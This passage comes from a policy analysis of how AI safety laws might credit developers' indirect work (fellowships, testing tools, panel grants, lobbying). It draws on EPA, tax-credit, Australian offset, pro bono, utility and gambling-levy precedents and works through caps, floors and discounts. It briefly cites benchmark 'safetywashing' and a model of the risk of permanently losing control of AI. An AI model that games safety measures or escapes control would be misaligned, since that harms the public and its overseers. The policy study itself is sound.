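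An AI developer has many shared costs of this kind. Its safety researchers share a building and data centres with everyone else, and its lawyers review safety reports between other jobs. A developer could move a few percent of each cost into its safety budget and honestly believe the split was fair. A rule that counts only the direct costs of listed activities would prevent most of this and be easy to audit.

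Copying the whole rule would be a mistake, though. An insurer's activity must be based on evidence-based medicine, accepted clinical practice or the criteria of a recognised professional body, and its results must be measurable. AI safety has few accepted practices, so the same condition would exclude most exploratory research, which is arguably the most under-supplied kind of safety work. A regulator would need some way to approve unproven work, perhaps through a small panel of scientists, and would have to accept that some of it will achieve nothing.

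The insurance rule also lets an insurer count an activity that helps people who aren't its customers, but only if helping them costs nothing extra. Under that rule, the developer in the earlier example could count the $5 million it spent on a testing tool but not the $200,000 it spent on publishing the tool, which was the only money it spent on other people. The regulation makes an exception for public health campaigns run with state or local health departments, so its drafters evidently saw some value in work for the wider public.

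### Additionality in a proposed tax credit

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 proposal from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would create a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To be eligible, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. A scheme that counts indirect work toward safety obligations could use the same rules.

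The comparison with the previous year is supposed to ensure that the government pays for new research. How well it does so depends on a detail. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates the proposal with a fictional company called Matrix that has $40 million of qualifying spending, and applies the 25 percent to all of it. Last year's spending therefore decides whether Matrix gets a credit but not how large it is. The alternative is to credit only the increase:

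| Last year | This year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $40 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $39 million | $40 million | $10 million | $0.25 million |
| $40 million | $40 million | None | None |

In the second row, crediting all spending gives the company $10 million for $1 million of extra research. (It's not entirely clear that the credit is worth that much. Haykel describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which at the 21 percent federal rate would save Matrix only $2.1 million.)

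Crediting only the increase is much better value, but it still rewards uneven spending. A developer that spends $40 million every year gets nothing, while one that alternates between $20 million and $40 million collects $5 million every second year, despite doing a quarter less research over time. Setting the baseline at the highest annual spending of the past four years would stop this, although a developer might then hesitate to fund an expensive one-off project.

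Growth is a bigger problem, because in a fast-growing industry a developer would often exceed last year's safety spending without changing its plans. Suppose its research budget doubles from $400 million to $800 million and its safety spending rises from $40 million to $50 million. It passes the test even though safety has fallen from 10 percent of the budget to about 6 percent.

The EPA's policy uses several checks instead. The company must certify that it wasn't already planning the project, which depends on its honesty. The other rules are easier to verify:

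- The project can't start before the EPA has identified a violation.
- Work that is standard practice in the industry generally doesn't qualify. Compliance audits, for example, earn credit mainly for small businesses and for small communities or state and local governments, because most large companies do them anyway.
- The project can't be likely to make a profit within five years, or three for small businesses and small communities.

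The rule on standard practice would suit AI particularly well. If most large developers already run safety fellowships, a regulator could refuse to credit these programmes at large developers and still credit them at a small company that has never had one, without having to guess at anyone's intentions.

Publication lets outsiders see what the public has paid for and turns private research into a public good, though it doesn't prove that the research is additional. The proposal sensibly allows developers to remove details for security reasons, because a paper on how to steal model weights could do damage. But a developer could then publish very little and still claim the full amount, so the authority should at least see the complete version.

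Eight fields would qualify: AI security, safety, alignment, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between humans and AI. Collaboration could cover ordinary work on making a chatbot easier to use. Governance means the "development of oversight frameworks and risk management practices", and a company could argue that this includes drafting a bill it wants Congress to pass. Such a list may do little harm in a tax incentive, which is meant to encourage research in general, but it would be far too broad as a list of substitutes for testing one's own model.

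### Independence and the Bristol-Myers Squibb chair

In 2005 federal prosecutors in New Jersey agreed to defer a criminal case against the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb over accounting fraud. One of several conditions was that the company endow a chair in business ethics at Seton Hall University's law school. Christopher Christie, the US attorney who made the agreement, had graduated from that school.

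The chair would pass a fairly loose nexus test, since dishonest accounting is a question of business ethics. It may also have been a worthwhile gift, but the public had no good way to tell whether Christie's office had accepted it for its subject or out of loyalty to his old school, and a prosecutor shouldn't be able to create that doubt.

The Justice Department tightened its guidance in 2008, telling prosecutors not to require payments to charities, schools or other organisations that were neither victims of the crime nor helping to repair its harm. The department's *Guidelines and Limitations for Settlement Agreements Involving Payments to Non-Governmental Third Parties* (2024) describes later limits that went further. A 2017 memo restricted payments to third parties in civil and criminal settlements, and a 2020 rule added the restrictions to the department's regulations and expressly included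 supplemental environmental projects.

The department revoked that rule in May 2022, but according to *The Return of the Supplemental Environmental Project*, the new conditions still barred payments made solely for general public education, for generalised research or as unrestricted donations. In February 2025 the department withdrew its guidance on using these projects, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), and the attorney general signalled that payments to outside groups would again be restricted.

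The policy thus changed direction three times in eight years. This matters for field-building because it is slow. A developer might commit to a five-year fellowship programme in return for credit, then cancel it if the credit were abolished in the third year.

The EPA dealt with favouritism by forbidding its staff to choose or recommend the organisation that carries out a project or benefits from it. The company chooses, and the agency can object only on grounds such as experience or competence. This rule would have prevented the problem at Seton Hall, but it lets the company pick a friend. That may well be the greater danger for AI safety, because a developer's friends could include the people who evaluate its models. A credit scheme would need to stop both the regulator and the developer from choosing who gets the money.

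### Applying the tests to AI

The table gives rough verdicts on five kinds of indirect work.

| Project | Nexus | Definition | Additionality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship that mainly recruits for its sponsor | Weak | Clear costs | Doubtful | Poor |
| Open testing tool | Strong if it tests for the right danger | Only the cost of sharing it | Good for a new release | Fairly good |
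| Safety research that improves the product | Often strong | Hard to separate | Poor | Poor without outside review |
| Grant chosen by an independent panel | Depends on the fund's subject | Clear costs | Good if the gift is new | Good |
| Lobbying | Disputed | Disputed | Poor | Poor |

#### A fellowship that recruits for its sponsor

Suppose a developer pays 20 fellows $50,000 each for six months, or $1 million in total, and then hires 12 of them. For the company, this is a long job interview. It would have had to recruit for those 12 jobs anyway, and the new hires' salaries will count as direct work if they go on to test its models. Counting their fellowships as well would give the company credit for its own recruitment.

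The case for crediting the other eight fellows is stronger, because the field gains people the developer has trained. A regulator could wait a year and then credit $50,000 for each one working on safety elsewhere, up to $400,000. But the developer has presumably hired the fellows it liked best, so it would get credit for those it turned down. The regulator could instead require another institution to select and host the fellows, and bar the developer from hiring them for a year. That would make the programme more independent but put the fellows at some disadvantage, since they may have applied because they wanted a job with the developer. On balance, recruiting programmes should probably get no credit.

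#### An open testing tool

A tool that checks whether models help with biological weapons has a clear nexus to a duty to prevent such help. It also resembles the training for other firms that the EPA allowed. In the earlier example, only the $200,000 for sharing the tool would be additional. (How much credit each dollar should earn is a separate question.)

The developer should also be able to claim the $200,000 only once. The EPA made companies certify that they wouldn't get credit for a project in another enforcement action. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could get credit for the same tool from California, New York and a federal agency.

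Independence is less of a concern with tools than with grants, but it still matters. A developer's tool may test mainly for faults that the developer has already fixed, which would make its models seem safer than a rival's. Before giving credit, the regulator could have outsiders run the tool on several companies' models.

#### Safety research that also improves the product

Ren and colleagues studied the overlap between safety and capability measures in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They gave each of many language models a single capability score based on its results on standard tests of ability, then checked how closely the models' results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on a widely used test of truthfulness. A company could therefore improve its safety results just by training a more capable model, and present this as progress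 in safety research. Other benchmarks did not show this pattern. On a test of dangerous knowledge, for instance, more capable models tended to score as less safe because they knew more.

These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since then. However, Gan's 2026 work on computing power and Anthropic's revision of its training tasks, both described earlier, suggest that the underlying problem remains.

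A regulator could turn the method into an eligibility test. Suppose a safety score normally rises by 0.8 points for every point of capability, and a developer's new model gains 10 points of capability and 12 points of safety. The regulator would expect 8 points of safety from the capability gain alone, so only the other 4 could support a claim for credit.

The weakness of this test is that a safety gain can be real even when it correlates with capability. If a model stops giving false medical advice, its users are safer whether or not the same change makes it better at mathematics. The correlation does suggest that the company had a commercial reason to pay for the research and would probably have done it anyway. The comparison is therefore more useful for checking additionality than for measuring safety. The EPA's limit on profitable projects follows the same logic.

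Most research of this kind is also direct work when a developer does it on its own models. It can count towards the duty as direct work, so the developer needs extra credit only for the cost of sharing the results.

#### A grant chosen by an independent panel

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, the fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, is the nearest current example. This type of arrangement does well on independence, but it would not qualify under the EPA's rules because the donor gives cash, doesn't know which projects the money will support, and takes no responsibility for completing them.

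Two of the tests conflict here, because the more freedom the panel has, the harder it is to say in advance how the money relates to a particular danger. A reasonable compromise is to restrict the fund to one subject, such as methods for detecting whether a model can help with biological weapons, and leave every decision within that subject to the panel. The donor would pay the full amount at the start so that it couldn't threaten to withhold next year's money. Panel members couldn't hold shares in the company or take a job there soon after serving.

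The body that runs the fund also needs some independence from the regulator. The UK AI Security Institute both tests developers' models and funds research, and a developer might hope that a gift to the fund would earn it a friendlier evaluation. There is no sign that this has happened, but a credit scheme would make such gifts larger and more common. It would be safer for the panel to sit outside any institution that evaluates the donors.

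With these conditions, panel grants and open tools are the strongest of the five candidates for credit.

#### Lobbying

AI companies and their leaders have funded political campaigns with different aims. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports a single national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Meta has financed its own political funds to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

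The first two groups opposed each other directly in New York. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, as an early target when he ran for Congress. A fund linked to Public First Action then spent money to support him.

Suppose one developer claimed $20 million in credit for helping Bores and another claimed the same amount for opposing him. If the regulator accepted both claims, the developers could do $40 million less direct work while their campaigns largely cancelled each other out. If it accepted only one, it would be deciding which candidate was better for safety. Both sides could make a case. Supporters of a single national framework, for example, can argue that conflicting state rules waste effort that should go into testing. In the United States, a regulator that rewarded one side's political speech would also risk a First Amendment challenge.

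Lobbying also does badly on the other tests. Companies in most industries lobby without any credit for it, so little of the spending would be additional. A developer can sincerely support a safety law that burdens its competitors more than itself, and the regulator would struggle to tell how much of the campaign served the public. Other laws already exclude political spending in similar ways. US companies generally can't deduct lobbying or campaign spending from their taxable income, and India's corporate social responsibility rules don't let companies count donations to political parties.

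The best argument for including advocacy is that it may achieve more than anything else on the list. In the earlier example, $30 million of direct work removed 1 unit of expected harm, so $20 million would remove about 0.67. If a law would remove 200 units by making every developer more careful, a $20 million campaign that raised its chance of passing by 1 percentage point would remove 2 units on average, or three times as much. Excluding all advocacy would push developers towards less controversial projects that may matter less.

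That could well be true of some campaigns. But the calculation depends on knowing that the law would help and that opponents won't raise more money in response, and both are disputed. It also supports campaigning, which a developer can do without credit, rather than letting the developer test its own models less. Excluding lobbying and election spending therefore seems right.

The exclusion shouldn't cover every contact with government. Standards bodies and legislators need technical evidence that often only developers have, such as how frequently a test misses a dangerous model. A regulator could credit the staff time a developer spends answering a public body's request for such evidence, if the developer publishes the full answer. The credit would have to be the same whether or not the results embarrassed the developer.

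## Caps, floors and discounts on credit

Once a project has passed the eligibility tests, the regulator must decide how much direct work it can replace. A cap is the largest share of a duty that indirect work may fulfil. A floor is the least direct work that a developer must do, however much indirect work it does. A discount counts each dollar of indirect work as less than a dollar of direct work. The cap gives direct work most of its protection. A discount on its own tends to select the wrong projects, even though it looks like an extra safeguard.

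### The compliance formula

Let R be the amount that the law requires, D the developer's direct work and I its eligible indirect work, all in dollars. The cap c is a share of R, and the discount factor d is the value of one dollar of indirect work. The developer complies when

D + min(dI, cR) ≥ R

The term min(dI, cR) is the credit. It equals dI, the discounted value of the indirect work, until that reaches the cap. After that it stays at cR, however much more the developer gives. Since the credit can never exceed cR, direct work has to cover the rest:

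D ≥ R − cR = (1 − c)R

A cap on credit for indirect work creates a floor under direct work. A harsher discount doesn't change that floor, but a developer then needs more indirect work to reduce its direct work to that level.

Take a requirement of $300 million, a cap of 10 percent and a discount factor of 0.5:

| Indirect work | Credit | Direct work still required | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
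| None | None | $300 million | $300 million |
| $30 million | $15 million | $285 million | $315 million |
| $60 million | $30 million | $270 million | $330 million |
| $100 million | $30 million | $270 million | $370 million |

In the opening case, a $30 million fellowship gift reduced the developer's direct work to $270 million. Under this rule, the same gift reduces it only to $285 million. The developer would have to give $60 million in fellowships to reach the floor, and would receive no credit for anything above that amount.

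### Raising the requirement along with the credit

At the floor, the developer does $30 million less direct work than it would without credit. Lawmakers can prevent this by raising the requirement when they introduce the credit. To keep direct work at the old level R, the new requirement R′ has to satisfy (1 − c)R′ = R, which gives

R′ = R / (1 − c)

With a cap of 10 percent, R′ is $300 million ÷ 0.9, or $333.3 million. (Adding 10 percent to get $330 million isn't quite enough, because the floor would then be $297 million.) The developer can do either $333.3 million of direct work, or $300 million of direct work and $66.7 million of indirect work. Either way, it does at least as much direct work as the old law required.

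The increase gets steep as the cap rises:

| Cap | Requirement that keeps direct work at $300 million | Largest possible credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $333.3 million | $33.3 million |
| 20% | $375 million | $75 million |
| 50% | $600 million | $300 million |

A critic may object that lawmakers who can require $333.3 million could require all of it to be direct. Compared with that law, credit reduces direct work by up to $33.3 million. Whether this is a loss depends on what else lawmakers could have passed. If developers would have blocked a larger duty limited to direct work but accepted a flexible one, the public gets the extra work without any reduction in direct work.

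This would be simpler as two duties, one for $300 million that only direct work can fulfil and another for $33.3 million that either kind can. Both versions initially require the same thing, but the single formula is easier to weaken later. If a future legislature raised the cap to 20 percent and left the requirement at $333.3 million, the floor for direct work would drop to $266.7 million, and few people outside the industry would notice.

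### Australia's 90 percent rule

Australia has used a cap of this kind since 2012. Under its main national environmental law, the EPBC Act, a company whose project will damage a threatened species' habitat must compensate with "offsets". National EPA's *Offset policy principles* explains that in most cases at least 90 percent of the compensation must be direct, meaning that it benefits the same species on the ground, for example by restoring land or controlling feral animals. Up to 10 percent can be indirect, such as research or public education.

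Habitat and research have no natural common unit, so the calculation uses money. According to Australian Government guidance, a company can calculate the indirect part from the cost of its direct offset. If full compensation in koala habitat would cost $10 million, the company might restore nine tenths of that habitat and put $1 million into koala research.

The research has to meet fairly demanding conditions. National EPA's *Direct and indirect offsets* asks for a clear link to the affected species, peer review, publication that meets the standard of an international journal, and findings that somebody is likely to use. A company may exceed 10 percent on two grounds:

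- More research or education would clearly benefit the species more than direct offsets would.
- Scientists know so little about the species that nobody can tell whether a direct offset would help.

Saving money isn't an acceptable reason. Both accepted grounds have plausible equivalents in AI. Outside research may sometimes reduce a risk more than further work inside the company would, and for some dangers nobody has yet invented a reliable test. Paying for research on such tests, though, doesn't make the current model any safer to release.

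Australian law deals with that last problem by requiring a company to first avoid damage, then reduce it, then repair what it can. The company may offset only the damage that remains. For an AI developer, the first three steps correspond to testing, securing and fixing its own model. Even a "direct" offset makes up for damage in one place with an improvement in another. The 10 percent cap is therefore closer to a rule about what a developer should do for the public after it has made its model as safe as it reasonably can. It is not a precedent for letting a developer skip a tenth of its safety work.

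#### How well the 90 percent worked

The cap did not ensure that the direct work was good. Graeme Samuel, a former competition regulator, reviewed the Act in 2020 and found that companies too often went straight to offsets instead of avoiding damage. The government's *Draft Offset Standard policy paper* reports that he also found that many offsets were badly designed, some left the environment worse off overall, and the public could not find out where the approved offsets were or how good they were.

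Officials checked 342 approvals between June 2023 and March 2024, and about one in seven did not comply with its offset conditions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Australia's national audit office, ANAO, had earlier judged the environment department's handling of approvals "not effective", partly because the department had no proper performance measures or quality checks. The main complaint is that companies designed direct offsets badly or never delivered them, not that they spent too much on research.

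#### The 2025 reform

Parliament overhauled the Act in late 2025, and a binding standard for offsets came into force in August 2026. Project approvals were to follow it from 1 December 2026 at the latest, but Hamilton Locke's *Australia's National Environmental Standards are here* (2026) warns that transitional rules may apply to projects already under assessment.

The new standard replaces the percentage with a test of priority. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *EPBC Act* (2026), a company may use an indirect offset only where an official conservation plan identifies it as a higher priority for the species. That seems stricter than the old policy in most cases, because without such a plan the permitted share falls from 10 percent to nothing. But where a plan does favour research, there is no percentage cap on research's share of the compensation. In May 2026 the Environmental Defenders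 Office, a legal charity, objected to the lack of a cap in the draft. In its *Submission Guide* (2026), it asked the government to bring back the 90 percent minimum.

The definition of a plan has also widened. Shea, Rafie and colleagues (2026), in *New National Environmental Standards for Offsets, Community Engagement and Data*, point out that the final text includes state and territory conservation documents, which gives companies more chances to find one that favours research. An earlier government paper was also stricter about ranking. The Biodiversity Council, a group of Australian scientists, quotes it as requiring the plan to rank the indirect offset as the "highest priority", rather than just a higher priority.

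For AI, the equivalent would be a regulator's list of dangers for which outside research matters more than further work by developers. Unlike a flat cap, the list would prevent developers from choosing the subject themselves. But they would lobby over what it includes, and a single entry could let them meet an entire duty through indirect work. A regulator that adopts such a list should therefore keep the cap as well.

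Australian companies can also pay a charge into a public restoration fund instead of choosing an offset. The standard's eight principles, including the one that restricts indirect offsets, cover the companies' own offsets. EDO's *First four EPBC Standards have been made* (2026) says it is unclear whether the principles will also apply to what the fund buys. An AI law could easily leave a similar gap. If it capped fellowships at 10 percent but let developers replace direct work with a fee that funds fellowships, the cap would achieve very little. The cap has to cover every way of replacing direct work, including payments to the government.

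### The priority rule for lawyers' unpaid work

Lawyers in the United States have a looser version of a floor. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 6.1 asks each lawyer to aim for at least 50 hours of free or low-cost legal service a year, according to North Carolina Central University's *ABA Model Rule 6.1*. "A substantial majority" of those hours should go, without a fee, to people of limited means or to organisations that mainly address their needs. Lawyers can spend the remaining hours on a wider range of work, including improving the law and the legal profession, for instance by sitting on a bar association committee.

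The committee work is fairly similar to indirect safety work. It may help thousands of poor clients in the long run, but it doesn't provide a lawyer for a tenant who has an eviction hearing this month. Under the rule, both kinds of work have value, but helping the tenant takes priority.

States have changed the model rule in instructive ways:

| Version | Target per year | Hours for people of limited means |
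|---|---|---|
| Model rule | 50 hours | A substantial majority |
| Minnesota | 50 hours | A substantial majority |
| Massachusetts | 25 hours | The purpose of the whole target |
| Washington State, 2003 | 30 hours | No set share |

Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 6.1 Voluntary Pro Bono Publico Service* keeps the model rule's order of priority. Massachusetts halved the target to 25 hours and in return left out the model rule's provision on service to non-profit organisations. If "substantial majority" means 60 percent, the model rule's target for poor clients is 30 hours, close to the Massachusetts figure. A small duty limited to direct work can therefore secure nearly as much direct work as a larger duty that also credits other work.

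*Pro Bono Service*, a chapter on Washington's rules, reports that the state lowered its target and dropped the preference for poor clients. This is more worrying because a lawyer there could apparently reach 30 hours without representing any poor clients. In the formula's terms, Washington raised the cap to 100 percent and removed the floor.

The term "substantial majority" is imprecise. It could mean 60 percent of the hours (30) or 80 percent (40). This vagueness does little harm in an aspirational rule for lawyers, but it would be a serious flaw in an enforceable AI law because a developer's lawyers would argue for 51 percent. On a $300 million requirement, the difference between 51 and 80 percent is $87 million of direct work.

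But an AI regulator could borrow the idea of putting direct work first. A cap doesn't control when the work is done, so a developer could fund its fellowships in January, fall behind on its direct work and ask for leniency in December. The regulator could refuse any credit for the year until an auditor confirms that the developer has done the direct work required by the floor.

### Why a discount alone fails

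A discount gives the regulator a margin for error. With a discount factor of 0.5, the developer must spend $60 million on indirect work to avoid $30 million of direct work. The exchange lowers total risk as long as a dollar of indirect work does more than half as much good as a dollar of the direct work it replaces. A regulator that can't estimate the effect of fellowships well might reasonably want that margin.

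The trouble is that developers choose the projects, and they care about what a project costs them after any benefits they get back. Suppose a fellowship programme returns 60 cents per dollar in recruiting value, because the developer hires some of the fellows and saves on its usual recruitment. A grant to an independent university group returns nothing. If r is the private return on each dollar, the developer's net cost for each dollar of credit is

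net cost = (1 − r) / d

The fellowship costs $0.40 ÷ 0.5, or $0.80, for each dollar that counts. The grant costs $1.00 ÷ 0.5, or $2.00, and direct work with no private return costs $1.00.

| Work | Private return per dollar | Net cost with no discount | Net cost at d = 0.5 | Net cost at d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | None | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Fellowship that feeds recruitment | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.33 |
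| Independent grant | None | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.33 |

A discount factor of 0.5 leads the developer to drop the public-spirited grant but still fund the self-serving fellowship. To earn the full $30 million of credit through the fellowship, it spends $60 million and gets back $36 million in recruiting value, for a net cost of $24 million. This is $6 million less than the direct work would have cost. Earning the same credit through grants would cost $60 million.

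A harsher discount makes this worse. Indirect work is cheaper than direct work only if r is greater than 1 − d, so a project must return more than 50 cents per dollar at a discount factor of 0.5, and more than 70 cents at a factor of 0.3. Developers are also most likely to fund these higher-return projects without any credit, so a harsher discount increases both the regulator's margin for error and the margin it needs.

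The example is too pessimistic in assuming that direct work brings the developer no benefit, since better testing prevents outages and lawsuits. If direct work returned 30 cents per dollar, it would cost $0.70, and a developer that cared only about money would choose it over the fellowship, which would cost $0.80. Without the discount, the fellowship would cost only $0.40 and the developer would choose that instead, so the discount would protect direct work. The independent grant would still be the least attractive choice.

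One remedy is to credit only the cost that the developer doesn't get back. A dollar spent on the fellowship would earn 40 cents of credit, and a dollar spent on the grant would earn a full dollar. Each dollar of credit would then have a net cost of $1.00 under either project, so the developer would no longer gain by choosing the self-serving one. However, the regulator doesn't know how much the developer gets back, and a developer that wants credit will understate it. The regulator would probably have to exclude obvious recruiting programmes and set rates for broad categories of other projects.

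#### Rates in the US research tax credit

The US research tax credit already uses rates of this kind. Under section 41 of the tax code, a company's basic credit is 20 percent of its qualifying research spending above a base amount. Qualifying in-house spending counts in full, but generally only 65 percent of payments to outside contractors does. The share rises to 75 percent for payments to a qualified research consortium, a tax-exempt research organisation that does the work on behalf of the company and at least one unrelated taxpayer.

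| How the company spends $100 above the base | Amount that counts | Tax credit at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| In-house research | $100 | $20 |
| Outside contractor | $65 | $13 |
| Research consortium | $75 | $15 |

The usual explanation for the 65 percent is that a contractor's bill includes overhead and profit, while a company's in-house claim mostly covers wages, supplies and computer time. The lower rate makes the two roughly comparable and doesn't imply that outside research is worth less, so an AI regulator couldn't use 0.65 as an estimate of what fellowships are worth relative to testing.

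The consortium rate is a more useful model. When a company shares research with others, it presumably keeps less of the benefit for itself, and the tax code gives it a better rate. A flat discount does the opposite. If an AI law counted a fellowship run by the donor at 0.4 and a grant chosen by an independent panel at 1.0, both would cost the developer $1.00 per dollar of credit in the example above. The rates would be rough, but they would at least give less credit to spending that benefits the developer more.

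The tax code also sensibly counts advance payments for contract research in the period when the research happens. Under a similar rule, a developer that paid $30 million upfront for a five-year fellowship programme with equal annual costs would earn credit on $6 million a year, so it could not use the whole payment to reduce its direct work in a single year.

### Dividing credit for a shared result

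Spending is a poor measure of some indirect work, because a cheap piece of technical evidence can decide whether a law passes and an expensive campaign can fail. California has therefore tried crediting results. The California Public Utilities Commission sets goals for how much energy the big utilities must help customers save. The utilities can meet part of these goals by advocating stricter efficiency standards for buildings and appliances, which earns them credit for a share of the energy that the standards save.

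Independent evaluators calculate the share in several steps. The numbers here are invented:

1. They estimate what a new standard for water heaters would save if everybody obeyed it, say 1,000 units of energy a year.
2. They multiply by the rate of compliance. At 80 percent, 800 units remain.
3. They subtract what customers would have saved without the standard, because some would have bought efficient heaters anyway. If that is 200 units, 600 remain.
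4. They estimate how much of the standard's adoption was due to the utilities' work. If the answer is 62 percent, the utilities get 372 units.
5. They divide those units among the utilities.

Step 4 is the hardest, because state officials, manufacturers and environmental groups also work on each standard. The evaluators have scored the utilities on three contributions: developing test methods, supplying the draft text and technical evidence, and showing that the standard is feasible. They weight each contribution by how much it mattered for that standard:

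| Contribution | Weight | Utilities' share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Draft text and evidence | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Showing feasibility | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 62% |

The scores are judgements, and a different panel could easily have chosen 45 or 75 percent. But unlike a credit for spending, this method gives no credit for a failed campaign, and it prevents several parties from each claiming the whole of a result they brought about together. If five AI developers each gave $1 million to a testing tool that removes 2 units of harm, the method would divide the 2 units among them and any other contributors. Without such a rule, each developer might claim all 2, for a total of 10.

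The method doesn't deal with a company that lobbies against stricter standards. Southern California Gas (SoCalGas) loses sales when appliances use less gas. In 2018 the commission found that the company had used customers' money to oppose stricter standards, and barred it from the advocacy programme except to pay its share of the costs. SoCalGas continued some of this advocacy at customers' expense, and in 2022 the commission fined it $9.8 million.

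A formula that only adds credit would not have penalized this. A utility that helped pass three standards and fought a fourth would get credit for the three and lose nothing for the fourth. A fairer rule would subtract the savings that its opposition prevented or delayed. The regulator would then have to examine everything the company says to lawmakers, including through trade associations. Even in the fairly clear case of SoCalGas, the fine came about four years after the ban.

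California's commission also has advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It wants to lower energy use, which engineers can measure, and a more efficient water heater saves a predictable amount. AI safety has no comparable unit of measurement, which is a further reason to leave lobbying out of a credit scheme. California's method could work better for open testing tools, because the regulator can at least count the developers that adopt a tool and ask what they would have used instead.

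### Quality and conduct duties

A floor of $270 million guarantees that the developer spends at least that much on work that counts as direct, but it doesn't guarantee how much risk the work removes. Suppose a developer's $300 million of direct work consists of $180 million for security, $90 million for standard tests and $30 million for investigating strange behaviour in its models. If credit lets it cut $30 million, it could cut each by a tenth or stop the investigations altogether. The formula treats these cuts as equal. The multitask model suggests that the investigations would often be cut first, because they produce the least for a regulator to see.

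A developer can also appear to meet the floor by overstating its spending, for instance by valuing its own computing time at the price it charges customers. Accounting rules can prevent this, as can a duty measured in computing power instead of money, but neither shows whether the tests were any good. Independent people need to check the results, because strict rules on what counts as indirect work achieve little if nobody checks the direct work. Australia's experience suggests that these people also need the money and authority to follow up.

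For conduct duties, the cap on credit should be zero, which makes the floor 100 percent. Suppose a developer has to test ten models for their ability to help with biological weapons, and a 10 percent cap lets it skip one test in return for funding fellowships. If only one of the models is dangerous, nearly all the risk comes from that model, so nine tests out of ten may provide much less than 90 percent of the safety. The developer also decides which model to leave out, and it may well choose the one it expects to fail. Similarly, a company allowed to withhold one incident report in ten will withhold the most embarrassing one.

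Lowering the cap doesn't help, because skipping one test can be enough to miss the dangerous model. A regulator may still waive a test on strong evidence about the model itself, as the EU's Code of Practice does in allowing exemptions from external evaluations.

A law could well contain both kinds of duty. The cost of the mandatory tests, reports and audits would then count as direct work towards the spending duty, but reaching the spending floor would not excuse any of them. If M is the cost of everything that the conduct duties require, the developer's direct work has to satisfy

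D ≥ max((1 − c)R, M)

where max takes the larger of the two amounts. With a spending floor of $270 million and $280 million of mandatory work, the developer can use only $20 million of credit, for which it needs $40 million of indirect work at a factor of 0.5. If the mandatory work costs $300 million or more, credit can't reduce its direct work at all.

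## Supporting indirect work without giving credit for it

A legislature that keeps the direct duties in full does not need most of the caps, discounts and eligibility tests. In the opening case, the developer would still owe $300 million of work on its own models. Money for the fellowships would come from a compulsory levy, companies that want public recognition, or a body the industry funds jointly.

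### Britain's gambling levy

Until April 2025, gambling companies in Britain had to contribute every year to organisations working on research, education or treatment, but they chose the amount, so a token gift could satisfy the rule. Britain then replaced these contributions with a statutory levy. The Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025), the regulator's guidance to operators, warns that any further gifts "will not count towards your statutory levy", so a company that gives £500,000 to an addiction charity still owes the full levy.

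*Statutory gambling levy*, a British government guidance page, lists the rates. For most licences, these apply to the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win back.

| Licensed activity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Most online operators, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Land-based casinos and betting | 0.5% |
| On-course bookmakers, adult gaming centres, land-based bingo | 0.2% |
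| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, machine technical licences | 0.1% |

An online casino with a yield of £200 million therefore pays £2.2 million. Half of that goes to treatment, which NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments commission. Thirty percent goes to prevention and 20 percent to research, mostly through the national funder UK Research and Innovation. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year.

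Operators that pay it must still follow the rest of their licence conditions, such as looking out for customers who show signs of harm and letting people ban themselves from gambling. A company that pays late can lose its licence.

The levy does well on independence. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister described the proceeds as public money and said that statutory bodies should make the key spending decisions. A clinic can't lose next year's grant by annoying a particular casino. (Its funding does still rise and fall with the amount people gamble, and a levy on AI revenue would give safety researchers a similar mild interest in the industry's growth.)

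Britain still gives one operator credit. The National Lottery is exempt from the levy, partly because it already contributes to research, prevention and treatment. If an AI levy had a similar exemption, every large developer would apply for it, and the arguments about eligibility would start again.

There was also confusion over which revenue the tax covered. In September 2025 the Gambling Commission billed operators for revenue from customers abroad, then concluded that the regulations covered only customers in Great Britain and promised refunds. California would have to decide whether to tax developers' revenue from customers elsewhere, since they have customers all over the world.

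A levy of 0.1 percent on an AI developer's revenue of $30 billion would raise the $30 million for the fellowships. Britain's top rate of 1.1 percent would raise $330 million, more than the entire direct duty.

Levy money can't easily replace some of what developers now give, such as the mentoring OpenAI's fellows get from its staff. Companies may also end voluntary programmes once they have to pay. The British government seems to have worried about this, since it made protecting existing treatment and support services during the transition a priority in its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* of the levy. It is too early to know whether the new system reduces harm. The coordination centre for the research programme was due to launch only in April 2026, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament.

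### Who should pay for safety compute

A levy in cash leaves the developer to decide what to give up in order to pay it. That choice can affect risk, as Gan's model of computing power shows. The model covers one lab during an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The lab initially devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The monthly danger of permanently losing control of AI is

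danger = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger from having models of a given capability around for a month, k is the danger from each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by about 0.69 halves all later danger. Safety compute adds to S with diminishing returns, so going from 5 to 10 percent of the total speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

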